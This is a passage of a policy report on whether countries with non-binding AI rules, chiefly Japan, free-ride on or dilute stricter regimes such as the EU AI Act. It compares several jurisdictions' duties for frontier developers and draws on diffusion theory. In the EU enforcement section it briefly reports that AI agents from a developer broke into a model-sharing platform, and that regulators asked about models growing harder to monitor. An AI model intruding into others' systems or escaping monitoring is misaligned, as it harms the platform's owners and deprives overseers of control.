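# Do countries with non-binding AI rules free-ride on or dilute stricter regimes abroad?

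## What would it mean for a soft-law country to free-ride on or dilute another's AI rules?

Governments can limit the risks of advanced AI through hard law, meaning legally binding rules backed by enforcement, or soft law, meaning rules, guidance or voluntary codes that carry no legal penalty for ignoring them. The European Union relies on hard law for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer of such a model that breaks the EU's AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a Japanese news report. Japan relies on soft law. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses are to cooperate with government measures and the state is to give them guidance and advice, according to the official English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).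 None of the Act's 28 articles contains a penalty.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell ChatGPT and Claude in both Tokyo and Paris, usually with the same underlying model. The Japanese Act does not mention foreign firms, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that debates in the Diet, Japan's parliament, made clear that lawmakers expect it to cover them. A company in San Francisco therefore faces advice in Japan and the threat of fines in Europe for the same software. If the threat of fines makes the company test that software more thoroughly, Japanese users also get the tested version, at no expense to Japan. A rich market that asks for less might also make the European rules harder to maintain.

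Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. The EU and Japan must therefore both govern models built by foreign companies. Only 22% of the provisions in the sample are in binding law, and the EU is the only jurisdiction in it that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Strict regimes, which place binding and enforceable safety duties on AI developers, are thus rare, although California, home to several frontier developers, also has one. Japan is a soft-law regime because its main instruments for governing developers are non-binding, even though a statute sets them up.

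Ignoring a soft-law rule may have serious consequences even without a legal penalty. The law firm Baker McKenzie points to the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data contracts, which become a contractual requirement when farmers buy smart equipment with a government subsidy. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, adds that Japanese firms fear for their reputations and expect harsher rules later if they ignore guidance, and she thinks foreign firms risk tighter oversight as well. But in November 2026 a government working group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under the Act, 日本時事新聞 reported. The group did not name the companies or specify the inquiries.

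International lawyers deal with such cases by treating hardness as a matter of degree. Under the definition in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000), law is hard when it is binding, is precise, and delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party, and it softens as any of the three weakens. Japan's duty to cooperate is vague and no court or regulator can punish a breach of it, so it is soft on that scale too. For a company deciding whether to comply, the clearest dividing line is whether a breach carries a legal penalty, and Japan may soon cross it. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill with penalties, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*). The government has yet to submit the bill to the Diet.

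### Why safety work on one model can serve every market

Frontier safety practice is what frontier developers do to limit severe risks, including evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, adding safeguards, protecting models from theft, reporting incidents, and sometimes delaying or withholding a release. Much of this work consists of model-level measures, which a developer takes once and which benefit every market. For example, if a developer finds during testing that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon and trains that behaviour out before release, the correction applies in every country where the company sells the model.

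Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it, as with a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the idea to AI safety and concludes that markets supply too little of it. A developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, and governments face the same problem when they regulate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an analysis of British policy, describes the dilemma for a middle-sized market. Overly strict and broad rules might deprive UK citizens of the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk, while doing nothing would leave them exposed with few tools to defend themselves. A government that reasons this way has a motive to leave regulation to other countries.

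Free-riding has limits. Companies can switch on some safety measures, such as user checks and content labels, market by market, so a country that doesn't require them may not get them. Safety research also needs scarce computing power and specialists, and a developer can keep its findings to itself. Schwab and colleagues also describe a dispute over how much of EU compliance applies to the model itself. On one view, the model stays the same everywhere and only the paperwork changes, so a firm can cheaply give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model, and that tailoring a model to each market costs too much. The more the second view holds, the more a soft-law country can free-ride on the EU's rules.

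How much one country's absence matters also depends on the kind of safety in question. Blomquist and colleagues borrow three patterns from the study of public goods:

- With "single best-shot" goods, one success serves everyone. A new method for verifying a model's behaviour is an example, and a country that contributes nothing to it does no damage.
- With "aggregate effort" goods, such as shared assessment standards, the contributions add up. Each absentee leaves the total smaller.
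- With "weakest link" goods, the poorest performer sets the level for all. If a developer can train a dangerous model under lax rules in one country, strict rules elsewhere protect nobody fully.

### Four relations between a soft-law regime and a strict one

A soft-law country free-rides on another's AI rules if it enjoys the safety they produce without sharing the cost of producing it. It dilutes them if its lax regime causes the stricter one to require, enforce or achieve less than it otherwise would. A soft-law regime could also complement a strict one by adding safety that the strict one would not have produced alone. Or the two might not interact, in which case each regime achieves the conduct it aims for and neither affects the other.

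Two of the four have close parallels in international law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that scholars had wrongly assumed that hard and soft law either substitute for or support each other. The two can also conflict, because a government unhappy with a binding agreement may promote a non-binding one to undermine it. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. Dilution is broader than this, because it doesn't require intent. Japan could weaken European rules without meaning to, simply by giving companies another place to do business. Shaffer and Pollack also expect hard law to soften mostly where powerful states disagree over who gains and who loses. On that hypothesis, pressure on the EU's rules is more likely to come from the United States than from Japan.

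| Relation | Firms' conduct | The strict regime's law and enforcement | The soft-law regime's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Firms set safeguards separately for each market. A change of rules in one leaves conduct in the other as it was. | Rules move for domestic reasons only. | Any amount, but its effects stay at home. |
| Complement | Firms do more than the strict regime alone would get from them. | Regulators use the other country's tests, reports or methods. Duties hold or grow. | Real spending on evaluations, incident information or shared methods, which others can use. |
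| Free-riding | Firms carry the strict regime's safeguards into the soft-law market, and would drop them there if the strict regime repealed them. | No change that anyone can trace to the soft-law regime, perhaps some complaint about bearing the cost alone. | Little or nothing, from a country that could afford more. |
| Dilution | Firms move training or release, or credibly threaten to. Or they lower safeguards in both markets. | Lawmakers cut, delay or narrow duties, or regulators hold back, because of the lighter rules abroad. | Large or small. A country can fund good research and still pull rules down. |

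No single column is enough to classify a case. Under both free-riding and complement, the same well-tested model would be on sale in Tokyo and Paris, so only the last column distinguishes them. Free-riding and no interaction look the same in the strict regime's laws, so telling them apart requires checking what firms do in the soft-law market after the strict rules change. Dilution is the hardest to establish, because a legislature can weaken a law for reasons unrelated to a soft-law regime elsewhere, such as domestic lobbying, trade threats from a third country or second thoughts. The relation can also differ from one measure to the next. Japan might free-ride on Europe's evaluation duties and in the same year complement them with its own evaluation methods.

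The most familiar route to dilution is forum shopping, in which a firm chooses where to train, release, establish itself or litigate so that it falls under lighter rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such relocation regulatory arbitrage and lists it among the problems that weak international coordination makes harder to handle. Tshilidzi Marwala warns of a race to the bottom in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, but cites no developer that has moved. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* leaves the question open and mentions the opposite possibility, that buyers everywhere might come to want "EU-compliant" AI as a mark of trust.

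Dilution can also happen when no one relocates and no law changes. If a developer screens its European customers but not its Japanese ones for signs of weapons research, someone planning an attack in Europe can open an account through Japan. The European rule then achieves less, even though firms fully comply with it.

Some signs are ambiguous even in principle. During the Japanese review, Anthropic's Japanese arm asked for a system in which one model evaluation and one report would count in every country, 日本時事新聞 reported. This would give Japan European-grade testing and save developers duplicate work if governments set the common evaluation at the strictest level, but it would dilute the stricter rules if they settled on whatever the least demanding government would accept.

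### Free-riding without harm, and dilution without free-riding

An example with invented numbers shows why free-riding and dilution should be kept separate. Suppose a thorough test for weapons-related capabilities costs 10 units, counting staff time and delay, and Europeans bear the full cost. People in the EU and Japan use the same model, so the test is worth 12 to people in the EU and 6 to people in Japan. The EU still gains 2 by requiring the test, and Japan gets its 6 for nothing. Japan is free-riding, but the EU is as well off as it would be if Japan did not exist.

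Suppose a second, deeper test costs another 10 and is worth 7 to the EU and 6 to Japan. Their combined gain of 13 exceeds the cost, but neither will require the test alone, so nobody runs it. Free-riding therefore does its damage by preventing extra safety that was worth buying, though Europe keeps the safety it already had. In practice the split of costs is less clear, because a developer that charges one price worldwide recovers part of the cost from its Japanese customers, who then help pay for European rules their government never voted on.

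Dilution can also happen without free-riding. Suppose the residents of two rival states use only their own country's models, and each model endangers only its own users. State A requires safety tests and State B never has. A's government fears that B will overtake it, so it abolishes the tests. B's laxity has led A to demand less, which is dilution. But B was not free-riding, because A's tests never protected anyone in B. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes real governments as being in a similar position, dismantling oversight because they believe dominance in AI will keep them safe. He considers the belief false, partly because technical leads vanish within months while the safeguards are lost permanently.

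### Compared with what?

Whether Japan's Act counts as a contribution depends on what would have existed without it. Japan previously governed AI through voluntary guidelines, and compared with those, the Act adds a statutory basis for inquiries and advice. In February 2024, 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, a group working with the ruling party's AI project team, drafted a legal framework for frontier models in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the group's bill would have moved Japan to hard law. The government took a milder approach. That December, its expert panel wanted a law that would let the state seek information from domestic and foreign firms, with regulation only where voluntary action could not be expected to work, as Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). Compared with the February draft, the Act is a retreat. The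 draft is a fairer baseline than a copy of the EU's law because Japanese experts close to the ruling party wrote it, although a proposed draft may be far from winning a parliamentary majority.

Weak AI rules are not necessarily better than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety rules that bind only the specialists can backfire, while well-placed standards on both the creator and the specialists can leave both better off. The result is theoretical, but it points to a risk for the many countries in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, where existing duties fall mostly on deployers, purchasers and platforms. It does not describe Japan, whose Act covers both developers and users of AI.

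Free-riding and dilution also call for different comparisons. Testing for free-riding means comparing what Japan contributed with what it could have contributed, while testing for dilution means comparing what the EU demanded with what it would have demanded had Japan and others been stricter. Evidence that Japan passed over a tougher law therefore supports a charge of free-riding but not one of dilution.

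All of this involves regulatory diffusion, in which one jurisdiction's rules affect another's rules or the conduct of firms there. The best-known form is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules shape conduct abroad, either because firms apply them everywhere or because other states copy them. When the Japanese working group explained in November 2026 why it now favoured binding duties, it cited the laws of the EU and California, and it wanted Japan's rules to fit with those abroad. In that case, stricter regimes influenced a soft-law country. Dilution would be the reverse, with a strict legislature deciding to require less because another country's rules are lax.

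## What do the binding and non-binding regimes ask of a frontier developer?

A fictional company in San Francisco earns €2 billion a year and has just trained a large language model, using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations on computers in Texas. In December 2026 it starts selling the model worldwide, through a chat app and a paid interface for other software firms. It has small offices in Paris and Tokyo. OpenAI and Anthropic are in much the same position on a larger scale.

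How much safety any country can live off depends on what the others can make this company do.

### When a model comes under the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold, under which a model counts if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training the company's model took 3,000 times that many operations. The rules cover any firm that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). They therefore apply to the company, which trained its model in Texas but makes it available in Europe.

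The Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the company kept its model in-house to speed up its own research, the general-purpose rules would apparently not apply to it, even if the model were dangerous.

A stricter set of duties applies to models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 51* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, puts a model in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act presumes that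 a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the company's model used thirty times that.

The company can contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). That would be hard for a model this large. The Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk is useful when a developer gets strong capabilities out of little computing power, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure as training methods improve.

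The company's first deadline may fall long before release. One of the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, says a provider should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. The recital explains that training on this scale takes a lot of planning, including booking computers in advance. A company that has reserved enough chips for 3 × 10^26 operations already knows that its model will meet the threshold.

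### The duties themselves

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. These duties mostly concern paperwork and transparency.

The systemic-risk duties come closer to what frontier developers do to limit severe harm. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the company must:

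- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including risks that stem from the model's development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
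- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Most of this is model-level work, so customers in Osaka benefit from it as well.

However, the words "at Union level" limit this duty to risks that would matter in Europe. Article 55 gives the company little reason to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests written in Japanese, unless it thinks an attacker could use that weakness against Europeans. A country with no evaluation duty of its own gets whatever protection carries over from the checks done for Europe.

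The information a company gives EU regulators reaches other countries even less readily than the safety benefits do. Article 55 puts everything the company hands over, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules, which let the Commission share confidential material only with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. Japanese users may therefore get a well-tested model while their government does not know what the tests found.

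### The Code of Practice

A company can't tell exactly what "adequate" and "state of the art" require, so the EU had independent experts write a code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every provider of a general-purpose model, and the third is only for the few that make the most advanced ones. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, which the Commission says reduces administrative work and gives more legal certainty.

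The safety chapter has ten commitments. Before release, the company would have to write a framework for managing severe risks and assess specified dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). It would also have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report on the model. In most cases outside evaluators must also examine the model. Where the Act says "without undue delay", the code sets fixed deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for lesser kinds of serious harm. If someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the company would have five days to report it.

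Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen the wrong approach to AI, according to Euronews.

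Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* also states. Nobody fines a company for declining to sign, but the duties that the code spells out are legally binding. For the imaginary company, signing mainly determines what evidence of compliance it should provide. Refusing might make sense if it expected to persuade the AI Office that a less demanding method was adequate, or if it objected to the code on principle.

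### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its rules on how providers must give technical access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings. Stan noted that refusing an information request can by itself bring a fine.

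For the imaginary company, 3% comes to €60 million. The €15 million figure matters only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also act against the models themselves. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". If the company made a quarter of its sales in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it €500 million in sales, more than eight times the maximum fine. The EU's decision in 2026 to delay other duties under the Act does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which was published while the delay was still under negotiation.

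The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the approach had been very cooperative until then and that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than they sounded. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not say which companies received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The only count, more than thirty providers, comes from a weaker source, the Spanish web-industry blog TIC's en la Web, in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*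 (2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Regulators in a soft-law regime cannot back such questions with a fine.

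The AI Office may not have enough staff to check the answers. It started with a new team of 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026, Associated Press). If the Spanish count is right, that is barely one official for each provider that received a request. Lawfare noted that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs ways to verify details such as evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. This is a serious weakness, because 38 people would struggle to catch a company that tested carelessly and reported confidently. The Act would then produce less safety, both for Europeans and for anyone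 free-riding on them.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

In Japan, the same company faces no threshold, notification requirement or mandatory test. The AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) summarizes it as requiring businesses to cooperate with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the duty more weakly, as an obligation to make reasonable efforts, which is common in Japanese legislation. There is no penalty under either reading, so the difference is mostly one of tone, though it could matter to a cautious legal department.

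Two articles of the Act set out what the company might have to cooperate with. Under Article 13, the government issues guidelines in line with international norms. A draft outline from November 2025 calls for transparency, sincere accountability and thorough safety from research bodies and businesses. These are general principles, whereas the EU's code includes deadlines measured in days. Under Article 16, the state gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice based on its findings. So if the model helped fraudsters in Japan, officials could ask the company what had happened, investigate and recommend changes. Under this Act, they could not order it to hand over documents, open up the model or stop selling it.

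The government's main way to put pressure on companies is publicity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Japanese news outlets have reported that the government could probably name uncooperative companies in cases of serious infringement. But the working group that complained of uncooperative companies in November 2026 did not name any.

AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report on which the Act builds, makes the case for leaving penalties out. It accepts that penalties make rules more effective, but says that lawmakers must define punishable conduct precisely, which takes time in a fast-moving field. It also says that Japanese firms take compliance so seriously that a new regulation could make them hold back products more than necessary. It adds that merely writing a duty into law exerts some discipline on domestic and foreign firms.

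Worry about over-cautious domestic firms is a weak reason to be lenient with the company in San Francisco, though it is a better reason in the case of a Japanese manufacturer. The panel observed that foreign firms supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use, and that distance can make their cooperation harder to get.

The panel wanted foreign firms covered because people in Japan can easily reach foreign AI services online, and because exempting foreign firms from any duty could put domestic ones at a disadvantage. It said the government should consider rules that expressly cover foreign businesses, and suggested working through a firm's Japanese branch or representative where there is one. The Act as passed has no such rule, so the basis for applying it to foreign companies is the panel's report and the debates in the Diet. This uncertainty matters little while companies can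 ignore the advice without penalty, but it would matter much more if ignoring it led to fines.

The company still has to obey Japan's ordinary law. The interim report lists fourteen risks from AI and, for all but one, the main laws that already apply, such as copyright law for copied characters and the criminal code for computer viruses. The exception is the possibility that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most tasks as well as people. The EU's code expressly lists this among the risks developers should assess, so here Japan depends most on what other governments, or the companies themselves, decide to do.

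The panel also doubted that size was the right trigger. It noted that highly capable models no longer need to be large, so governments should consider which features ought to count. The EU addressed this by keeping its size threshold and letting the Commission designate models below it, which requires officials who can judge a model's capabilities.

### The developer's home country

The US federal government asks for voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Meta signed it after turning down the EU's code. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan as continued reliance on self-regulation. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside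 safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The imaginary company meets both thresholds, so it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report each time it releases a new model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million.

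SB 53 largely lets the company set its own testing standard. The company writes a framework and can be penalised for not following it, so a less ambitious framework is easier to comply with. Article 55 of the EU AI Act at least requires the company's tests to reflect the state of the art.

In one respect, though, California requires more than the EU. Its large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A model used only inside the company would apparently fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI but not California's.

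New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The state has already opened registration. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois will then legally require something close to what the White House signatories promised.

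### South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore

South Korea has a binding law with small fines. Its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, expressly applies beyond the country's borders. The company must tell Korean users that they are dealing with AI. Its model, at 3 × 10^26 operations, is also above the 10^26 threshold at which the government's decree applies the law's duties to identify and reduce risks. Firms whose systems serve sensitive fields such as healthcare must plan for risks, protect users and maintain human oversight. The science ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the ministry promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. This report counts Korea as a strict regime because its law is binding, but the fine is trivial for the company, so if it complies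 it will be because of the ministry's orders or its own reputation.

The United Kingdom's latest instrument is a voluntary set of ten principles for responsible development, which the nonprofit Ditchley Foundation drafted. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to the principles in December 2026 (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The government's testing of frontier models also depends on developers' consent. General law on data protection and online safety still applies to developers' apps.

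Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in 2024, is voluntary guidance on nine areas, including incident reporting, testing and security. A 2026 framework, also voluntary, covers AI agents. A frontier developer that ignored either framework would face no penalty, although it might find it harder to win some business customers.

### The regimes side by side

The table shows what the imaginary company faces in December 2026, apart from the New York and Illinois laws, which start within weeks.

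| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Reach over foreign firms | Penalty | Regulator's access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation and copyright policy for all; evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models | Any provider that offers the model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall | Can demand documents and access to the model |
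| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Developing or using AI; no size threshold | Cooperate with government measures | Intended by lawmakers, absent from the text | None | Can ask and investigate, cannot compel |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and follow it; model reports; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Turns on computing power and revenue, with no exemption for firms based elsewhere | Up to $1 million per violation | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk |
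| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Covers developers based outside the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Registration and incident reports |
| Illinois: SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to New York's; annual independent audits from 2028 | Covers developers based outside the state | Civil penalties | Incident reports, later audits |
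| US federal: Joint Commitment | Signing | Outside auditors and internal controls | Signatories only, all American | None | Whatever signatories share |
| South Korea: AI Framework Act | Generative AI, sensitive uses, or training above 10^26 operations | Tell users about AI; manage risks | Express | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Ministry can investigate and order corrections |
| United Kingdom: Dumfries House Principles | Signing | Ten principles | Open to foreign developers, which are the main signatories | None | Voluntary |
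| Singapore: governance frameworks | None | Recommended practices | Addressed to all | None | Voluntary |

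## What does research on regulatory diffusion predict?

Political scientists studied how rules spread across borders in banking, tax and trade long before anyone regulated AI models, and they disagree about what happens when a strict regime and a lax one share a market. Under some of their theories, Japan's choice of soft law would make almost no difference to Europe.

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, asked why so many countries privatised, deregulated and democratised in the late twentieth century. They call this diffusion only when earlier choices abroad systematically influence a government's decisions. The alternative explanation is that each government responds independently to conditions at home or to a shock that affects every country. This explanation is strong for AI because every government watched the same models improve at the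 same time, so two countries that pass AI laws in the same year may not have influenced each other.

### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

Simmons and colleagues describe four mechanisms of diffusion. One is coercion, in which a powerful government or institution changes what a weaker country stands to gain or lose. In 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia rewrote its corporate bankruptcy law as a condition of receiving more money from the International Monetary Fund. Shaffer and Pollack recount how debtor companies and many private banks, which had had no say in the new law, then frustrated it in practice. A country with non-binding AI rules that gave in to similar pressure might likewise pass a strict law and enforce it weakly.

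A powerful country can also use coercion to weaken another country's rules. If Washington threatened European exports over the AI Act, the theory of coercion would predict a softer Act. To establish coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they favoured the policy and trace how they applied it. Even then the case may be unclear, since some governments accept IMF loans because they want outsiders to impose the conditions.

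Competition spreads rules without threats when a government changes its own to attract investment or help its exporters after a rival has done so. Developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, once their main competitors had signed them. When the United States reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, other liberal market economies followed most closely, and the reform had less influence on the coordinated economies of northern Europe.

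Competition is therefore strongest between similar countries. Japan's light rules should put more pressure on South Korea, Singapore or Britain, which might host the same laboratories and data centres, than on the EU, which is more likely to compare itself with the United States and China.

Learning occurs when results abroad change a government's beliefs about what works. This mechanism predicts that Japan will harden its rules if the EU's rules visibly prevent harm without driving services away, and that the EU will soften its rules if they only delay products. But governments hear about postponed launches immediately and don't see the accidents that testing prevented, so they may learn to prefer light rules until something goes badly wrong. They can also learn selectively. In the 1980s and 1990s, rich countries that were cutting their public sectors heeded evidence that cuts helped the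 economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

In emulation, governments copy what respected countries or experts treat as proper, whether or not it works for them. Many countries ratified labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights, but only the developed ones then spent more on welfare. Similarly, a country could pass an AI law with duties like Europe's to evaluate models, but have no officials able to interpret the evaluations. It would appear to have made its rules stricter but would still be free-riding.

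Japan's recent turn towards penalties shows how hard it is to tell these mechanisms apart. The working group cited the laws of the EU and California, which fits learning or emulation. It also complained that companies had ignored the government's inquiries, and that experience alone could lead a government to favour penalties. Learning would be the better explanation if the group had studied what the foreign laws achieved, but the EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there were few results to study.

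### The race to the bottom and the California effect

Competition can set off a race to the bottom. When several governments keep strict rules, firms gain nothing by moving among them. If one government then loosens its rules, for whatever reason, the others follow because they fear losing jobs and investment, even if investors merely believe that the looser rules are better for business. Holzinger and Knill (2004) describe the usual expectation that countries end up at the level of the most permissive one, with races to the top as special cases. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, notes that "race to the bottom" usually means that rules settle below the best level, not necessarily at the lowest that exists anywhere.

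The evidence for races to the bottom is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Simmons and colleagues call the findings on social spending decidedly mixed. They also report that a decade of careful research had not settled whether exposure to world markets made taxes more regressive.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite case, which he called the California effect. American law let California set stricter limits on car emissions than other states. Carmakers built cleaner cars because they could not give up the Californian market. Having paid for the change, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards towards California's.

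Which of the two occurs depends largely on what the rule covers. A rule about how or where a firm produces something encourages a race to the bottom if compliance is expensive, moving is cheap and several locations are suitable. A rule about what a firm may sell favours the California effect, because a firm can't avoid it by moving its factory. The California effect also requires that the market be too valuable to abandon and that making one version of the product cost less than making several. The cost condition is also central to the Brussels effect.

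The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply when a model is sold there, so the imaginary San Francisco company could move its training from Texas to Osaka and still owe the AI Office the same tests. This favours the California effect for models on the European market. But the EU's rules apparently don't cover a model that the company keeps for its own research, and regulators can't use a sale as leverage over it. That allows a race to the bottom, because a country that regulated internal use strictly might see the work move to one that did not. Safety could therefore improve for models on sale and decline for models used only inside companies.

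### When do other countries gain by copying?

Simmons built her model to explain why some lax jurisdictions adopt a stricter country's rules unprompted while others resist until forced. It starts with a dominant financial centre (the United States, often acting with Britain) adopting a new rule for domestic reasons. Because its market is so large, the centre would lose more by giving up the rule than by pressing others to change. It therefore does not join a race to the bottom, although smaller centres may still loosen their rules to compete with one another.

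The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether their refusal harms the dominant centre. Her four cases cover the four combinations:

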